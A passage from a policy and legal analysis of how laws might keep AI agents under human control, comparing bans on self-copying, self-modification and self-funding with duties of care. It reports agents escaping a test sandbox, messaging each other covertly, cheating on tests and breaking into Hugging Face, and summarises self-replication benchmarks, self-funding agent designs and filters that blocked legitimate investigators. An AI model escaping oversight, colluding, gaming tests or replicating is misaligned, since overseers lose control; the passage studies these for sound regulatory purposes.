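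Developers must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can count before anyone is hurt, provided that the model did it to subvert monitoring, that it happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and that it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

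The Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Office of Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) adds the ability to throttle, or slow down, a system. The bill itself only requires the Department of Homeland Security to consider making throttling mandatory.

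The department would set the details by regulation within 90 days and revisit them every year. Most of the duty's content would therefore be settled before companies had to act, so it is a rule by Kaplow's definition, even though it specifies a result and leaves the engineering to the company. It resembles a requirement for three feet of clearance beside a railway track, except that the bill does not yet contain the number. The bill also leaves open how fast a shutdown must be and whether it must reach copies on machines that the company does not run.

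If the department found that a "covered incident" had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order. The company could later go to court. Disobeying the order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations.

The definition of a covered incident is much more like a standard. It includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a model's concealment of its abilities or actions from monitoring, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in economic damage. It also includes any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. One of the bill's four examples of such a scenario is a model that gains unauthorised access to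 its own weights.

An incident that became public soon after the drafters finished gives some idea of how well these definitions apply to cases they hadn't seen. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated July 13. Three days later Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems, and on July 21 OpenAI said its own models were involved. According to Lieu's office, an OpenAI model had escaped its testing sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it.

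It is unclear whether the bill would have covered this. Covered incidents must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the test ended when the model left that environment. OpenAI could reply that the model was still working on the test. It is also unclear which companies the bill covers. Read literally, it covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, and a new model has no earnings from that year. The department could fix this when it updates the definitions. Still, a law that aims at an outcome can miss cases, as a list can, when its definitions leave them out.

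The duty also has a gap, because the bill requires a company to be able to stop a model but doesn't separately require it to watch for signs that the model should be stopped. A working off switch would have made no difference during the nearly two weeks in which OpenAI failed to notice that its agents had got onto the internet.

The bill has won over some people who are hesitant about bans, probably because it leaves every product legal. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who wanted a more measured approach than the Sanders-Casar bill, endorsed this one. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that cars can go fast because they have brakes, and that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers in higher-stakes markets. Lieu cites further hacks by rogue agents as a reason for Congress to act quickly in his office's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed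 this year* (2026).

### Borrowing from agency law and tort

Courts have long judged people who use discretion when acting for others. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, asks how much of the law on such relationships carries over to AI. He imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website from a $100,000 investment. No instructions could settle in advance which methods are allowed, when the agent should ask permission, or whether it may hand work to other agents. When the agent is a person, agency law fills such gaps with open-ended duties, including loyalty to the principal, the person the agent acts for.

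The duties of human agents transfer to AI agents better than the means of enforcing them. A human agent can lose money, a licence or their liberty, but an AI agent does not by default value any of these. Kolt warns against building agents that do, because an agent that valued its own money could have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its freedom might resist being switched off. The potential conflict of interest is also a reason to worry about agents that fund themselves. Monitoring is hard too, since agents can work faster and in greater numbers than people can follow, and AI monitors may share the faults of the agents they watch. Kolt concludes that governing agents will require new technical and legal infrastructure, including ways to make their activity visible and to assign liability for it. A legislature that followed this advice would have to place the enforceable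 duties on companies and users.

Yao offers a more detailed version for lawsuits, called the "Reasonable Agent" standard. Despite the name, it judges the developer's design, and a design passes if it has four features:

- The agent describes any high-risk action and gets confirmation before taking it.
- It shows its sources and its uncertainty when people may rely on its advice.
- It checks from time to time that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
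- The company keeps tamper-evident logs of prompts, actions and approvals.

Yao argues that judges can apply the standard without expertise in machine learning, because they can check the code, logs and interface for each feature. That makes much of the standard a checklist. Judges would still need to use judgment mainly in deciding what counts as "high-risk", a term that covers actions that are irreversible, financially material, legally consequential or likely to affect third parties. The first feature resembles Clause A's requirement of human approval each time, but it applies to a far wider class of actions and would have covered the Davos sponsorship.

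To decide who pays, Yao draws on two doctrines. A client who specifies only a result is usually not liable for how an independent contractor achieves it. An employer is usually not liable when an employee abandons the job for a "frolic". In Yao's account, the Davos agent resembles the contractor, and an agent that drifts into goals nobody gave it resembles the employee on a frolic. Both comparisons support not holding the user liable, but neither shows that the developer should pay. In the human cases the contractor or employee is liable, but an AI agent has nothing to pay with. Making the developer pay is a policy choice that needs its own justification, such as the developer's ability to build in a spending cap.

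Yao acknowledges that the standard also has practical weaknesses. Users may click "yes" out of habit. The company most likely to be sued also controls the logs, so Yao would let courts draw adverse conclusions when logs are missing or incomplete. Nobody has yet tested the framework against how courts decide cases.

### Attaching the duty to the company

A legislature that chooses a duty must also decide who owes it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers as organisations, rather than depend on a model's features or how people use it. Their sample text covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI.

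They make the case partly by pointing out problems with the alternatives. A threshold based on training compute raises questions such as whether to count the computing used to produce the training data, or a training run that failed. Laws based on use can cover too much. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, might have required a business to write an impact assessment because it advertised a job on social media, where an algorithm decides who sees the ad. Spending is easier to measure, and the set of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models.

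They also argue that many risks do not come from any single model. A developer might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or might combine two models that are harmless separately. American law often regulates banks as institutions for similar reasons, since a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product dangerous. Drugs, by contrast, do not usually become riskier after they leave the factory. AI agents are more like banks in this respect, because their safety depends on passwords, monitoring and staff, all of which can change after launch.

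Strictly, this argument is about who the law should cover, and Congress could impose Clause A on companies that spend $1 billion a year. But if the danger lies in how a whole organisation behaves, a general duty suits it better than a list of things a model must not do. The drawback is that a $1 billion threshold would exempt small operators, such as one person running an agent on a rented server, even though somebody with modest means could build an agent designed to support itself. SB 53 has the same limitation, and California's legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller developers may need further legislation in future.

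### What "control" means

Critics object that a duty of control doesn't help if nobody knows what control is, and SB 53 doesn't define it. The Code's wording is clearer because it refers to directing, modifying and shutting down a model, which a company can try to do and an inspector can watch. The word "reliably" is still open to interpretation, since a shutdown that works 99 times in 100 may be reliable enough for a travel agent's chatbot but not for a system with access to the electricity grid.

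The Kill Switch Act shows that a longer definition is not always a better one. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests. The agent has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended, so the bill could treat this as a loss-of-control scenario, which the company would have 15 days to report. The definition's four examples suggest that the drafters had more serious incidents in mind, but the examples follow the word "including", so they don't limit the definition.

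Agency law offers another reply, since courts have long applied the word "control" to human agents. They often ask whether the principal controlled how the work was done as well as what it was for. That test would suit Clause B poorly, because people use AI agents so that they don't have to direct each step, and almost every useful agent would fail it. Control in Clause B has to mean the ability to intervene, as it does in the Code.

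Ball and Ramakrishnan's work suggests a reason to accept some vagueness for now. They describe the dangerous properties of advanced models as "murky and contested", and think one of the main tasks of early regulation is to learn what those properties are. A precise definition written today could easily be wrong. This argument is more persuasive when the penalty is a fine, as it is in all three official texts, than if developers could go to prison for misjudging what a court would later call control.

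## The case for combining bans and duties

If a precise definition written today is likely to be wrong, a legislature could start with a general duty and replace parts of it with rules as it learns more. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends roughly this for companies that develop the most advanced AI. The paper uses "principle" for what lawyers usually call a standard. It contrasts a principle, such as the requirement that AI systems "should be safe and secure", with a rule, such as a requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol.

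Schuett and colleagues see the choice as one of degree, which a legislature can make separately for each requirement in a law. It can ask how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what conduct would reduce it, how much certainty companies need, and whether the companies' interests match the public's. Schuett and colleagues think a law can already specify what information developers must report about their models, but they would keep a duty to prevent misuse general because the techniques for preventing it keep changing. Developers have mostly trained models to refuse harmful requests, but newer research suggests that changing a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour may work better. A law that required refusal training would have tied companies to the older method.

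The same questions have different answers for different parts of a law on agents. A drafter can describe self-copying in a sentence, and human approval is an obvious way to limit it. Nobody can yet give such a short description of the monitoring needed to keep an agent under control through a month of unsupervised work. A drafter could therefore reasonably write a rule for self-copying and a duty for monitoring.

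### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues would begin with a law that requires developers to reduce risk to an acceptable level. Regulators would closely monitor how developers met this duty. They might demand a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. Meanwhile, the government would urgently hire people who can judge safety cases. More rules would follow as good practices emerged.

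Regulation has not always developed in this order. American nuclear regulators began with specific requirements for power plants. These did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident, the industry found them burdensome, and from the 1990s the regulators moved towards principles. Schuett and colleagues point out an important difference from AI, where companies know more than regulators. The military developed nuclear technology first, so nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry did.

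The proposal rests on seven assumptions:

- People understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, and the risks change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Frontier developers are in the best position to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
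- Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues say that if any of these is wrong, a more rule-heavy approach might be preferable. It could include a list of capabilities that models must not have, which is close to Clause A.

### How the assumptions have held up

OpenAI's reaction to the escape of July 2026 suggests that even the leading developers still understand the risks poorly. The company called the incident "unprecedented", according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The general danger was already known, since SB 53 had mentioned ten months earlier that models might evade their developer's control. But Schuett and colleagues ask whether experts understand the chain of events that leads to harm, and in this case the experts evidently did not.

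Safety practices have matured somewhat. In 2024 companies published safety plans voluntarily, and SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice have since based legal requirements on such plans, but both still let each company set its own risk thresholds. The July escape also began in a sandbox, so a fairly well-established precaution failed at one of the leading companies.

Schuett and colleagues expect developers to lead on safety because they employ many of the best researchers and can give them full access to models. OpenAI, for instance, developed the now common method of training models on human ratings of their answers. In July 2026, however, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to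 develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Although a company can design its own monitoring, it cannot easily check alone whether its rivals have slowed down.

The statement is also evidence of poor incentives, because companies that expected to slow down on their own would have had less reason to ask for help. Schuett and colleagues concede that assuming poor incentives could support either rules or principles. A company with bad incentives may interpret a principle to suit itself or look for loopholes in a rule, so it needs close oversight in both cases.

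American regulators still lack information. The sponsors of the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act want to give NIST, the federal standards agency, "the visibility it needs", which suggests that NIST lacks it now. The EU is further ahead. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the EU's AI Office would help companies comply during the first year, then gain enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. This is close to the sequence Schuett and colleagues recommend, but a few months of enforcement are not enough to show whether it works.

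It is also too early to say whether regulators are better at judging practices than at writing rules. They plausibly are for safety measures, since it is easier to find faults in a company's monitoring system than to design one. This is much less plausible for prohibitions. A legislature needs little engineering knowledge to require human approval before an agent copies itself, but a regulator needs a lot to judge whether a company can safely do without that approval.

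Schuett and colleagues had in mind companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which can afford lawyers. But Clause B also covers anyone who deploys an agent, including a person running one at home. Schuett and colleagues would not apply their regime to most AI companies, let alone individuals. For large developers, events since 2024 mostly favour their approach. The case for rules is stronger for simple prohibitions and for small deployers.

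### A ban that lifts on a condition

A drafter can make a ban conditional on the absence of some safeguard. In July 2026 a meeting of Nobel laureates at the Vatican adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. According to this Rome declaration, no organisation should begin, and no government should permit, fully automated recursive self-improvement "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". A statute could put it this way:

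> No person may run a fully automated process in which an AI system improves itself or builds its successor, unless that person can monitor the process and halt it at any time.

The ban names an activity, but the exception depends on a judgment about control, much as Clause B does. The declaration does not specify who should make that judgment. If developers make it themselves, the ban is not much stronger than the voluntary promises they have already made. Stan reports that Khanna's bill would leave the decision to a federal agency.

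Other bans, like the Sanders-Casar pause on advanced AI, end only when the government has written its rules. A company cannot end such a pause by building better safeguards, so it has less reason to work on safety. The pause does give companies a reason to want the rules finished, but officials who dislike the technology can prolong the pause by not writing them.

### A list with a general clause

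In *Catalogs*, Parchomovsky and Stein (2015) argue that lawyers have overlooked a third form of law besides rules and standards: the catalog, a list of specific items followed by general words that let courts add similar ones. Their main example, adapted from a Michigan statute, forbids leaving "an unattended dog, cat, or another pet" in a parked vehicle. A court cannot excuse someone who left a dog in the car, whatever the circumstances. It can add hamsters if it finds that people ordinarily keep them as pets, but not alligators, even if an alligator would suffer just as much, because people do not keep alligators at home as they keep cats and dogs.

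Courts therefore use the list to interpret the general words. Parchomovsky and Stein borrow the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of "family resemblance", in which the members of a group share overlapping features but no one feature is common to all of them. Courts look for what the listed items have in common, and each new decision gives later courts another example. This lets courts apply an old law to new technology. A federal statute on child sexual abuse material listed books, magazines, films and video tapes "or other matter", and in 1997 an appeals court held that the last phrase included computer disks.

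The method can also leave out serious harms. A court in Washington, D.C. held that a man who beat his wife's head against a toilet had not used a "dangerous weapon". The statute listed guns, knives and similar objects, and the court found a fixed toilet too unlike them, although it accepted that the injuries could be just as bad. Parchomovsky and Stein approve of the ruling, because a court that went by danger alone would be applying a standard. The method may be less suitable for a legislature that is mainly worried about unforeseen dangers.

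Clause A becomes a catalog if a drafter adds general words to the end of its list:

> ... or gain similar independence from the people responsible for it.

An agent that gets free computer time by deceiving a cloud company is not paying for its own operation, but it has gained much the same independence, so a court could reasonably add this to the list. The clause would not cover an agent that designs a weapon on its user's orders, because that agent has gained no independence.

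### Does the general clause bring back vagueness?

Parchomovsky and Stein claim that a well-drafted catalog is safe from constitutional challenges for being vague. The same year, in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a list with a general clause. A federal statute imposed a minimum of 15 years in prison on certain gun offenders with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". The definition included burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, and any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". Prosecutors argued that this general clause covered Samuel Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun.

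The case was the Court's fifth attempt in eight years to work out what the general words meant. The list of four crimes had not helped much, because nobody could tell how dangerous a typical burglary or extortion was, and the crimes were not very similar in other ways. Judges also had to assess an imagined "ordinary case" of each crime rather than what the defendant had actually done.

This last feature matters for AI laws because the Court said its decision did not cast doubt on laws that apply words such as "substantial risk" to a person's conduct on a particular occasion. A law on agents would be easier to defend in court if it required judging the particular agent and what it could do where it was running, rather than how dangerous agents of that type ordinarily are.

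A drafter can also state what the listed items have in common. Ziemnick (2025), in *The Association Game*, notes that courts struggle to find a common theme in lists, and that some scholars think judges use the search to bring in their own politics. The words "independence from the people responsible for it" in the catalog above supply a theme, but they are still open to argument. A sensible statute would therefore attach prison sentences only to the three named powers and civil penalties to the rest. The objection would then be much weaker, because nobody would go to prison for misreading the general words.

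### A rebuttable presumption

A presumption treats one fact as proof of another until somebody shows otherwise. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Its developer then has the duties that apply to systemic risk, including those in Article 55. The developer can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities do not create such a risk, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge.

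The Commission can reject arguments it finds unsubstantiated. It can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, according to the text of Article 52 published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The number therefore gives developers an early and fairly clear signal, but the Commission can depart from it in either direction. This flexibility is useful because a small model such as o1-mini can outperform much larger ones. A flat cutoff at the same number, like the one in the Sanders-Casar pause, treats harmless and dangerous large models alike.

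A law on agents could use a power in place of a number:

> If an agent can start copies of itself without human approval, a court must presume that the agent is outside effective human control unless its deployer proves otherwise.

Self-copying would then be legal for a deployer who could prove that people could find and stop every copy. If the evidence was unclear, the deployer would lose. This arrangement gives supporters of a ban some of what they want on the burden of proof, without a licensing system. It suits civil penalties better than criminal ones, since American prosecutors must prove every element of a crime.

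### A safe harbour

A safe harbour is a list of steps that automatically count as compliance. More than a million American employers use E-Verify, a federal database for checking whether a new employee may legally work. Texas Law's *Safe Harbors Aren’t Safe For All* (2025) explains that an employer who checks the database faces no penalty if the employee later turns out to be ineligible. Other ways of checking remain legal. The equivalent for agents might be:

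> A deployer takes reasonable care if it sets a spending limit for each agent, keeps a log of the agent's actions for one year, and tests every month whether it can shut the agent down.

The EU's Code of Practice offers something weaker, because a company that follows it could still be in breach.

Critics worry that people will do no more than a safe harbour requires. Research by Susan Morse, a law professor at the University of Texas, gives them some support. She observes that if the government promises not to question lobbyists who spend up to $10 on an official's food and drink, lobbyists tend to spend exactly $10. In 2004 Texas told school districts that it would not flag them for audit if no more than 8.5% of their students were in special education. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%, although the policy did not forbid a higher share.

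Morse (2025), in *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, worries mainly about people outside the safe harbour, whose legal behaviour others may treat as illegal. This is especially likely when an intermediary applies the rule. For example, a cloud company might refuse to host any agent without the listed precautions, even a simple one that was safe without them.

One reply is to keep updating the safe harbour's list of precautions. Sabel, Fung and Karkkainen, in *Beyond Backyard Environmentalism*, describe a "rolling-rule regime" for pollution. Local groups try their own methods and report the results, and regulators periodically use the reports to reset the minimum standards. A safe harbour for agents could work this way, with each year's list based on the precautions the best deployers took the year before. But a company may hesitate to report a costly precaution that would soon become compulsory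 in practice, so regulators would probably need the power to demand reports.

A drafter can also deny the protection to a company that knew of a danger the list did not address. For many small deployers, doing only what a decent list requires would be a large improvement on current practice. The objection is much stronger for frontier developers, who may be the only people able to think of the next precaution.

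### A duty that an agency turns into rules

The legislature can also state the aim and leave the detail to an agency:

> Deployers must keep their agents under effective human control. The agency must issue regulations stating what this requires and review them every year.

Schuett and colleagues expect most regulatory systems to combine general statutes, more detailed regulations and still more detailed voluntary standards. In the EU, a company that follows certain official standards is presumed to comply with the law. The AI Kill Switch Act's 90-day deadline for regulations leaves little time for the learning that Schuett and colleagues think should come before detailed rules.

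The drafter should also say whether the duty binds anyone before the regulations appear. If it does, companies begin under an open standard, but otherwise a slow agency can leave the law without effect. Annual reviews also burden the agency and the companies that have to keep up.

### Clauses A and B combined

These devices can fit into one provision:

The combined clause requires anyone who develops or deploys an AI agent to take reasonable care to prevent it from operating outside effective human control. It also bans deploying an agent that can, without human approval each time, start a copy of itself, change its own weights or code, pay for its own operation from funds it controls, or gain similar independence from the people responsible for it. The ban does not apply if the deployer has satisfied the agency that people can monitor the agent and promptly halt every copy. If an agent causes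 harm by using a power covered by the ban, a court in a civil case must presume that its developer and deployer breached the duty of care unless they prove that they took reasonable care. For agents without those powers, the agency must publish a list of precautions and revise it every year. A deployer that takes them all meets the duty, unless it knew of a danger that they did not address. Any breach of the clause carries a civil penalty, and knowingly deploying an agent with one of the three powers named in the ban is also a crime unless the exemption applies.

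The opening duty, from Clause B, covers agents like the one that agreed to the Davos sponsorship. The ban, from Clause A, lets officials act before an agent has done anything, and its general wording extends it beyond the three powers to closely related powers.

The exemption is for useful systems that the ban would otherwise prohibit, such as an agent that launches twenty copies of itself to search a large archive and can be stopped with one command. The presumption applies when something has already gone wrong and the company holds most of the evidence. It covers even exempt agents, so the agency's approval would not end a company's responsibility.

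The list of precautions protects only deployers. A bakery that uses an agent to order flour is protected if it follows the list. A frontier developer remains under the open duty because it can better handle the uncertainty and knows more about what might go wrong.

Unlike either original, the combined clause needs an agency with enough expertise to grant exemptions and keep the list up to date. The United States does not yet have such an agency. If the agency granted exemptions too readily, the ban would have very little effect, and if it granted none, the clause would be nearly as strict as Clause A. A legislature that expects to wait years for a competent agency could pass the duty, the ban and the penalties first, but the ban would stop some harmless agents in the meantime.

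## How well each form matches the danger

What people actually build determines how many harmless agents a ban would stop and how many dangerous ones it would miss. Five cases give some idea of these numbers. Two of them alarmed people in 2026, and the other three are ordinary business. For each, the questions are whether Clause A (the ban on named powers) or Clause B (the duty of reasonable care) would apply, and whether the people responsible could still direct, correct or stop the agent.

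### An agent designed to pay its own way

In February 2026 a developer known as Sigil announced an AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human", according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*. The project's public documentation, Conway Research's *Automaton*, describes a program that creates its own cryptocurrency wallet when first started and begins work on an instruction from its creator. It pays for computing from a balance it must keep topping up. If the balance runs low, the program switches to a cheaper AI model and drops inessential tasks, and at zero it stops. It can edit its own source code while running, apart from some protected files. A successful agent starts another on a new virtual machine, funds the new agent's wallet and writes its first instruction.

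Anyone who runs this program breaches Clause A three times over. The clause still has gaps. It bars any person from deploying such an agent, but here the first automaton deploys the second. A court would probably blame whoever started the first, although the wording doesn't quite provide for that. Conway Research would not be liable for publishing the code, because Clause A binds only deployers. The program also keeps rewriting a file that describes its own identity, which the clause probably does not cover.

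It is less obvious that an automaton is out of control. The documentation says that no human operator is required, but it also gives the creator the right to inspect every change the program makes to itself. That right alone doesn't let the creator stop the program, but the cloud company can close its virtual machine, and the companies that run the AI models it relies on can refuse its requests. EtherWorld similarly argues that a wallet does not make an agent independent while its models and hosting remain centralised. The documentation also only describes a design, and isn't evidence that any automaton has earned enough to support itself.

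Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, told Sigil that the project was "wrong". He worries about what he calls feedback distance, the gap between an AI's decisions and human correction of them. A larger gap increases the risk that the AI pursues the wrong goal. He is objecting to a lack of control, which Clause B addresses more directly than Clause A. Under Clause B, a deployer who set a spending limit and kept a working off switch might escape liability, while one who started an automaton and forgot about it probably would not.

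### The break-in at Hugging Face

The two companies involved supplied the basic facts of the July 2026 incident. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, in sandboxes that should have kept most of them off the internet and apart from each other. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

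The tasks were very hard, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal service. They got onto the internet, looked for ways to cheat on the test, and from July 10 worked their way into Hugging Face's systems. They later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A security alert on July 19 prompted the investigation that uncovered all this.

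Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose agents were involved. The disclosure reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack.

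OpenAI had launched all 1,200 agents itself, along with tens of thousands of others, and the agents recruited each other rather than replicating. OpenAI lets some agents delegate work to others, but that would matter only if a court counted subagents as copies. Hugging Face described the attackers' control software as "self-migrating", but that software is a tool the agents used, not a copy of the model.

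The other two powers were not clearly involved either. OpenAI did not report that any agent changed its own weights. Wijk and colleagues report that some agents altered software that carried out their commands, and a prosecutor might call that software part of the agent's code. OpenAI paid for the agents' computing, and the agents broke into another company's machines rather than paying to use them. On its most natural reading, Clause A therefore does not cover the leading incident of the year.

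A prosecutor could reply that Clause A forbids agents that *can* copy themselves, whether or not they do, and that an agent with administrator access to a research cluster might have been able to copy itself. But on this reading, a company could breach the clause unknowingly if the barrier around a capable agent was weaker than it thought. The prosecutor would also have to show that OpenAI had deployed the agents, although it was only testing them.

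Clause B avoids both problems, because it covers developers and does not depend on which powers an agent has. A court applying it would at least be deciding whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care to keep control, though it could decide either way. One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI also did not run its monitoring software on these tests, and it estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. In OpenAI's defence, it had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about.

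A longer list would have done better. The Sanders-Casar bill covers systems that bypass restrictions to hack into computers, although its sponsors introduced it two months after the incident. The miss is therefore more a fault of Clause A's choice of three powers than of lists in general. But each item added to a list also covers more harmless cases, as Hugging Face discovered during its investigation. Its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, but the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face had to use a model it could run on its own computers.

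### Three ordinary systems

Many online services start extra copies of a program when traffic rises and shut them down when it falls. Suppose a company does this with a customer-service agent. If ordinary scheduling software starts the copies, the agent has not copied itself, so Clause A does not apply. If the company lets the agent decide when to start them, Clause A forbids it, even though customers would see no difference and an engineer could shut down every copy with one command. Clause B permits the company to use either method.

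*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses much the same job to test for dangerous replication. Agents are asked to keep a service's workload balanced across its computers, and researchers check whether the agents replicate themselves. The researchers worry about agents that ignore resource limits, hide their copies or spread without permission. A drafter could limit Clause A to copying with those features, for example by banning only copies beyond a number that a person has set. The clause would then not restrict most cloud services.

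The next case is an AI lab whose models write most of its code. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. If a coding agent fixes a bug in the program it runs on and the fix takes effect without anyone's approval, the lab has breached Clause A, however trivial the bug. If an engineer approves each change, the lab complies, even if the engineer approves hundreds a day and reads few of them. Clause A does not apply if the model designs the training of its successor, although this is the recursive self-improvement that the American bills focus on.

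Clause B covers the design of a successor, but a judge would find it hard to apply, because a lab whose staff understand a little less of their code each month does not lose control on any particular day. The judge could compare the lab's precautions with those of other companies. After the July incident, for example, OpenAI began to require monitoring of all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools, and put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold.

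Consumer agents such as OpenAI's Dots make purchases for their users. Denton's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* mentions a *Washington Post* journalist whose shopping agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. Clause A does not apply to this purchase, because it did not help keep the agent running. The clause might apply if the agent used the journalist's card to buy itself more computing time to finish a task, depending on whether an agent "controls" a card that the journalist can cancel.

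Under Clause B, the egg case is similar to the Davos sponsorship but much smaller in scale. Most judges would probably treat it as a consumer complaint rather than a loss of control, but a strict judge might hold the company liable because a safeguard failed.

| Case | Out of human control? | Clause A | Clause B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton | Depends on whether anyone can and will stop it | Forbidden, on all three grounds | Breach if the deployer keeps no practical means of stopping it |
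| Hugging Face incident | Yes, until OpenAI noticed | Probably not covered | Covered, and a breach is arguable |
| Cloud workers | No | Forbidden if the agent starts them, allowed if other software does | No breach |
| AI lab | Unclear | Forbids small unapproved fixes, ignores work on a successor | Covered, but hard to judge |
| Shopping agents | Rarely | Usually allowed | Usually no breach |

### What counts as a copy

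Several entries for Clause A depend on what counts as an agent starting a copy of itself. Researchers who test for replication have used quite different definitions, so their results differ.

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested two AI systems at Fudan University in Shanghai. They told each system to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" and then left it alone. A trial succeeded if the system produced a separate copy that worked like the original and stayed running. The system built on Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in 5 of 10 trials, and the one built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 succeeded in 9 of 10. A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), reports that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves.

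These systems copied themselves because someone told them to. In the ten main trials, the copy ran on the same machine as the original, so turning off that machine would have stopped both. Pan and colleagues did, however, choose models whose weights anyone can download. They point out that a copy of an agent that relies on OpenAI's servers stops working when OpenAI shuts them down.

The 2025 RepliBench tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) come closer to measuring escape. They cover four groups of skills: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing them on other computers and staying in operation. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. The scoring was generous, since a model had ten attempts per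 task and needed only one success. AISI also tested the skills separately, and an agent that can do each step may still fail to do them all in a row.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) counts the results of the Fudan follow-up as weak evidence that AI can replicate autonomously and those of RepliBench as weak evidence that it can't. It rates the evidence overall as "speculative". The two results don't really conflict, because a system can be good at copying itself on request and still be unable to survive on its own.

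Uuk and colleagues covered models only up to mid-2025, and newer ones do much better. In May 2026 Air and colleagues published a test of the whole sequence, in which an agent had to break into another computer, install a working model there and start it. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Opus 4, released less than a year before Opus 4.6, had managed 6%. A much smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, also reached 33%. In a separate run, it spread through three further machines in under three hours after a single instruction. The target machines had no real defences, and Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines on the open internet would be the main obstacle.

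Claude and GPT did not install themselves in this test. Their weights stay on their developers' computers, so they installed Qwen. Read literally, Clause A would not treat this as replication, because Qwen is not a copy of Claude. The clause would apply to Fudan's copies, which were much easier to stop. A legislature could choose between at least three meanings:

- **Another running instance of the same program.** This covers Fudan's copies, an agent that starts its own cloud workers, and probably the automatons that other automatons start.
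- **Another instance with its own copy of the weights.** This still covers Fudan's copies. It leaves out new automatons, which use models that other companies run, and cloud workers that share one model.
- **Any capable agent that the first agent sets running beyond its operator's reach.** This leaves out Fudan's copies and the cloud workers, and covers Claude installing Qwen on a stranger's computer.

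The July incident falls outside all three meanings, because OpenAI had started the agents and could stop them once it noticed. The third matches the danger best, but to apply it, somebody has to decide what is beyond an operator's reach, which is the same judgment about control that Clause B requires.

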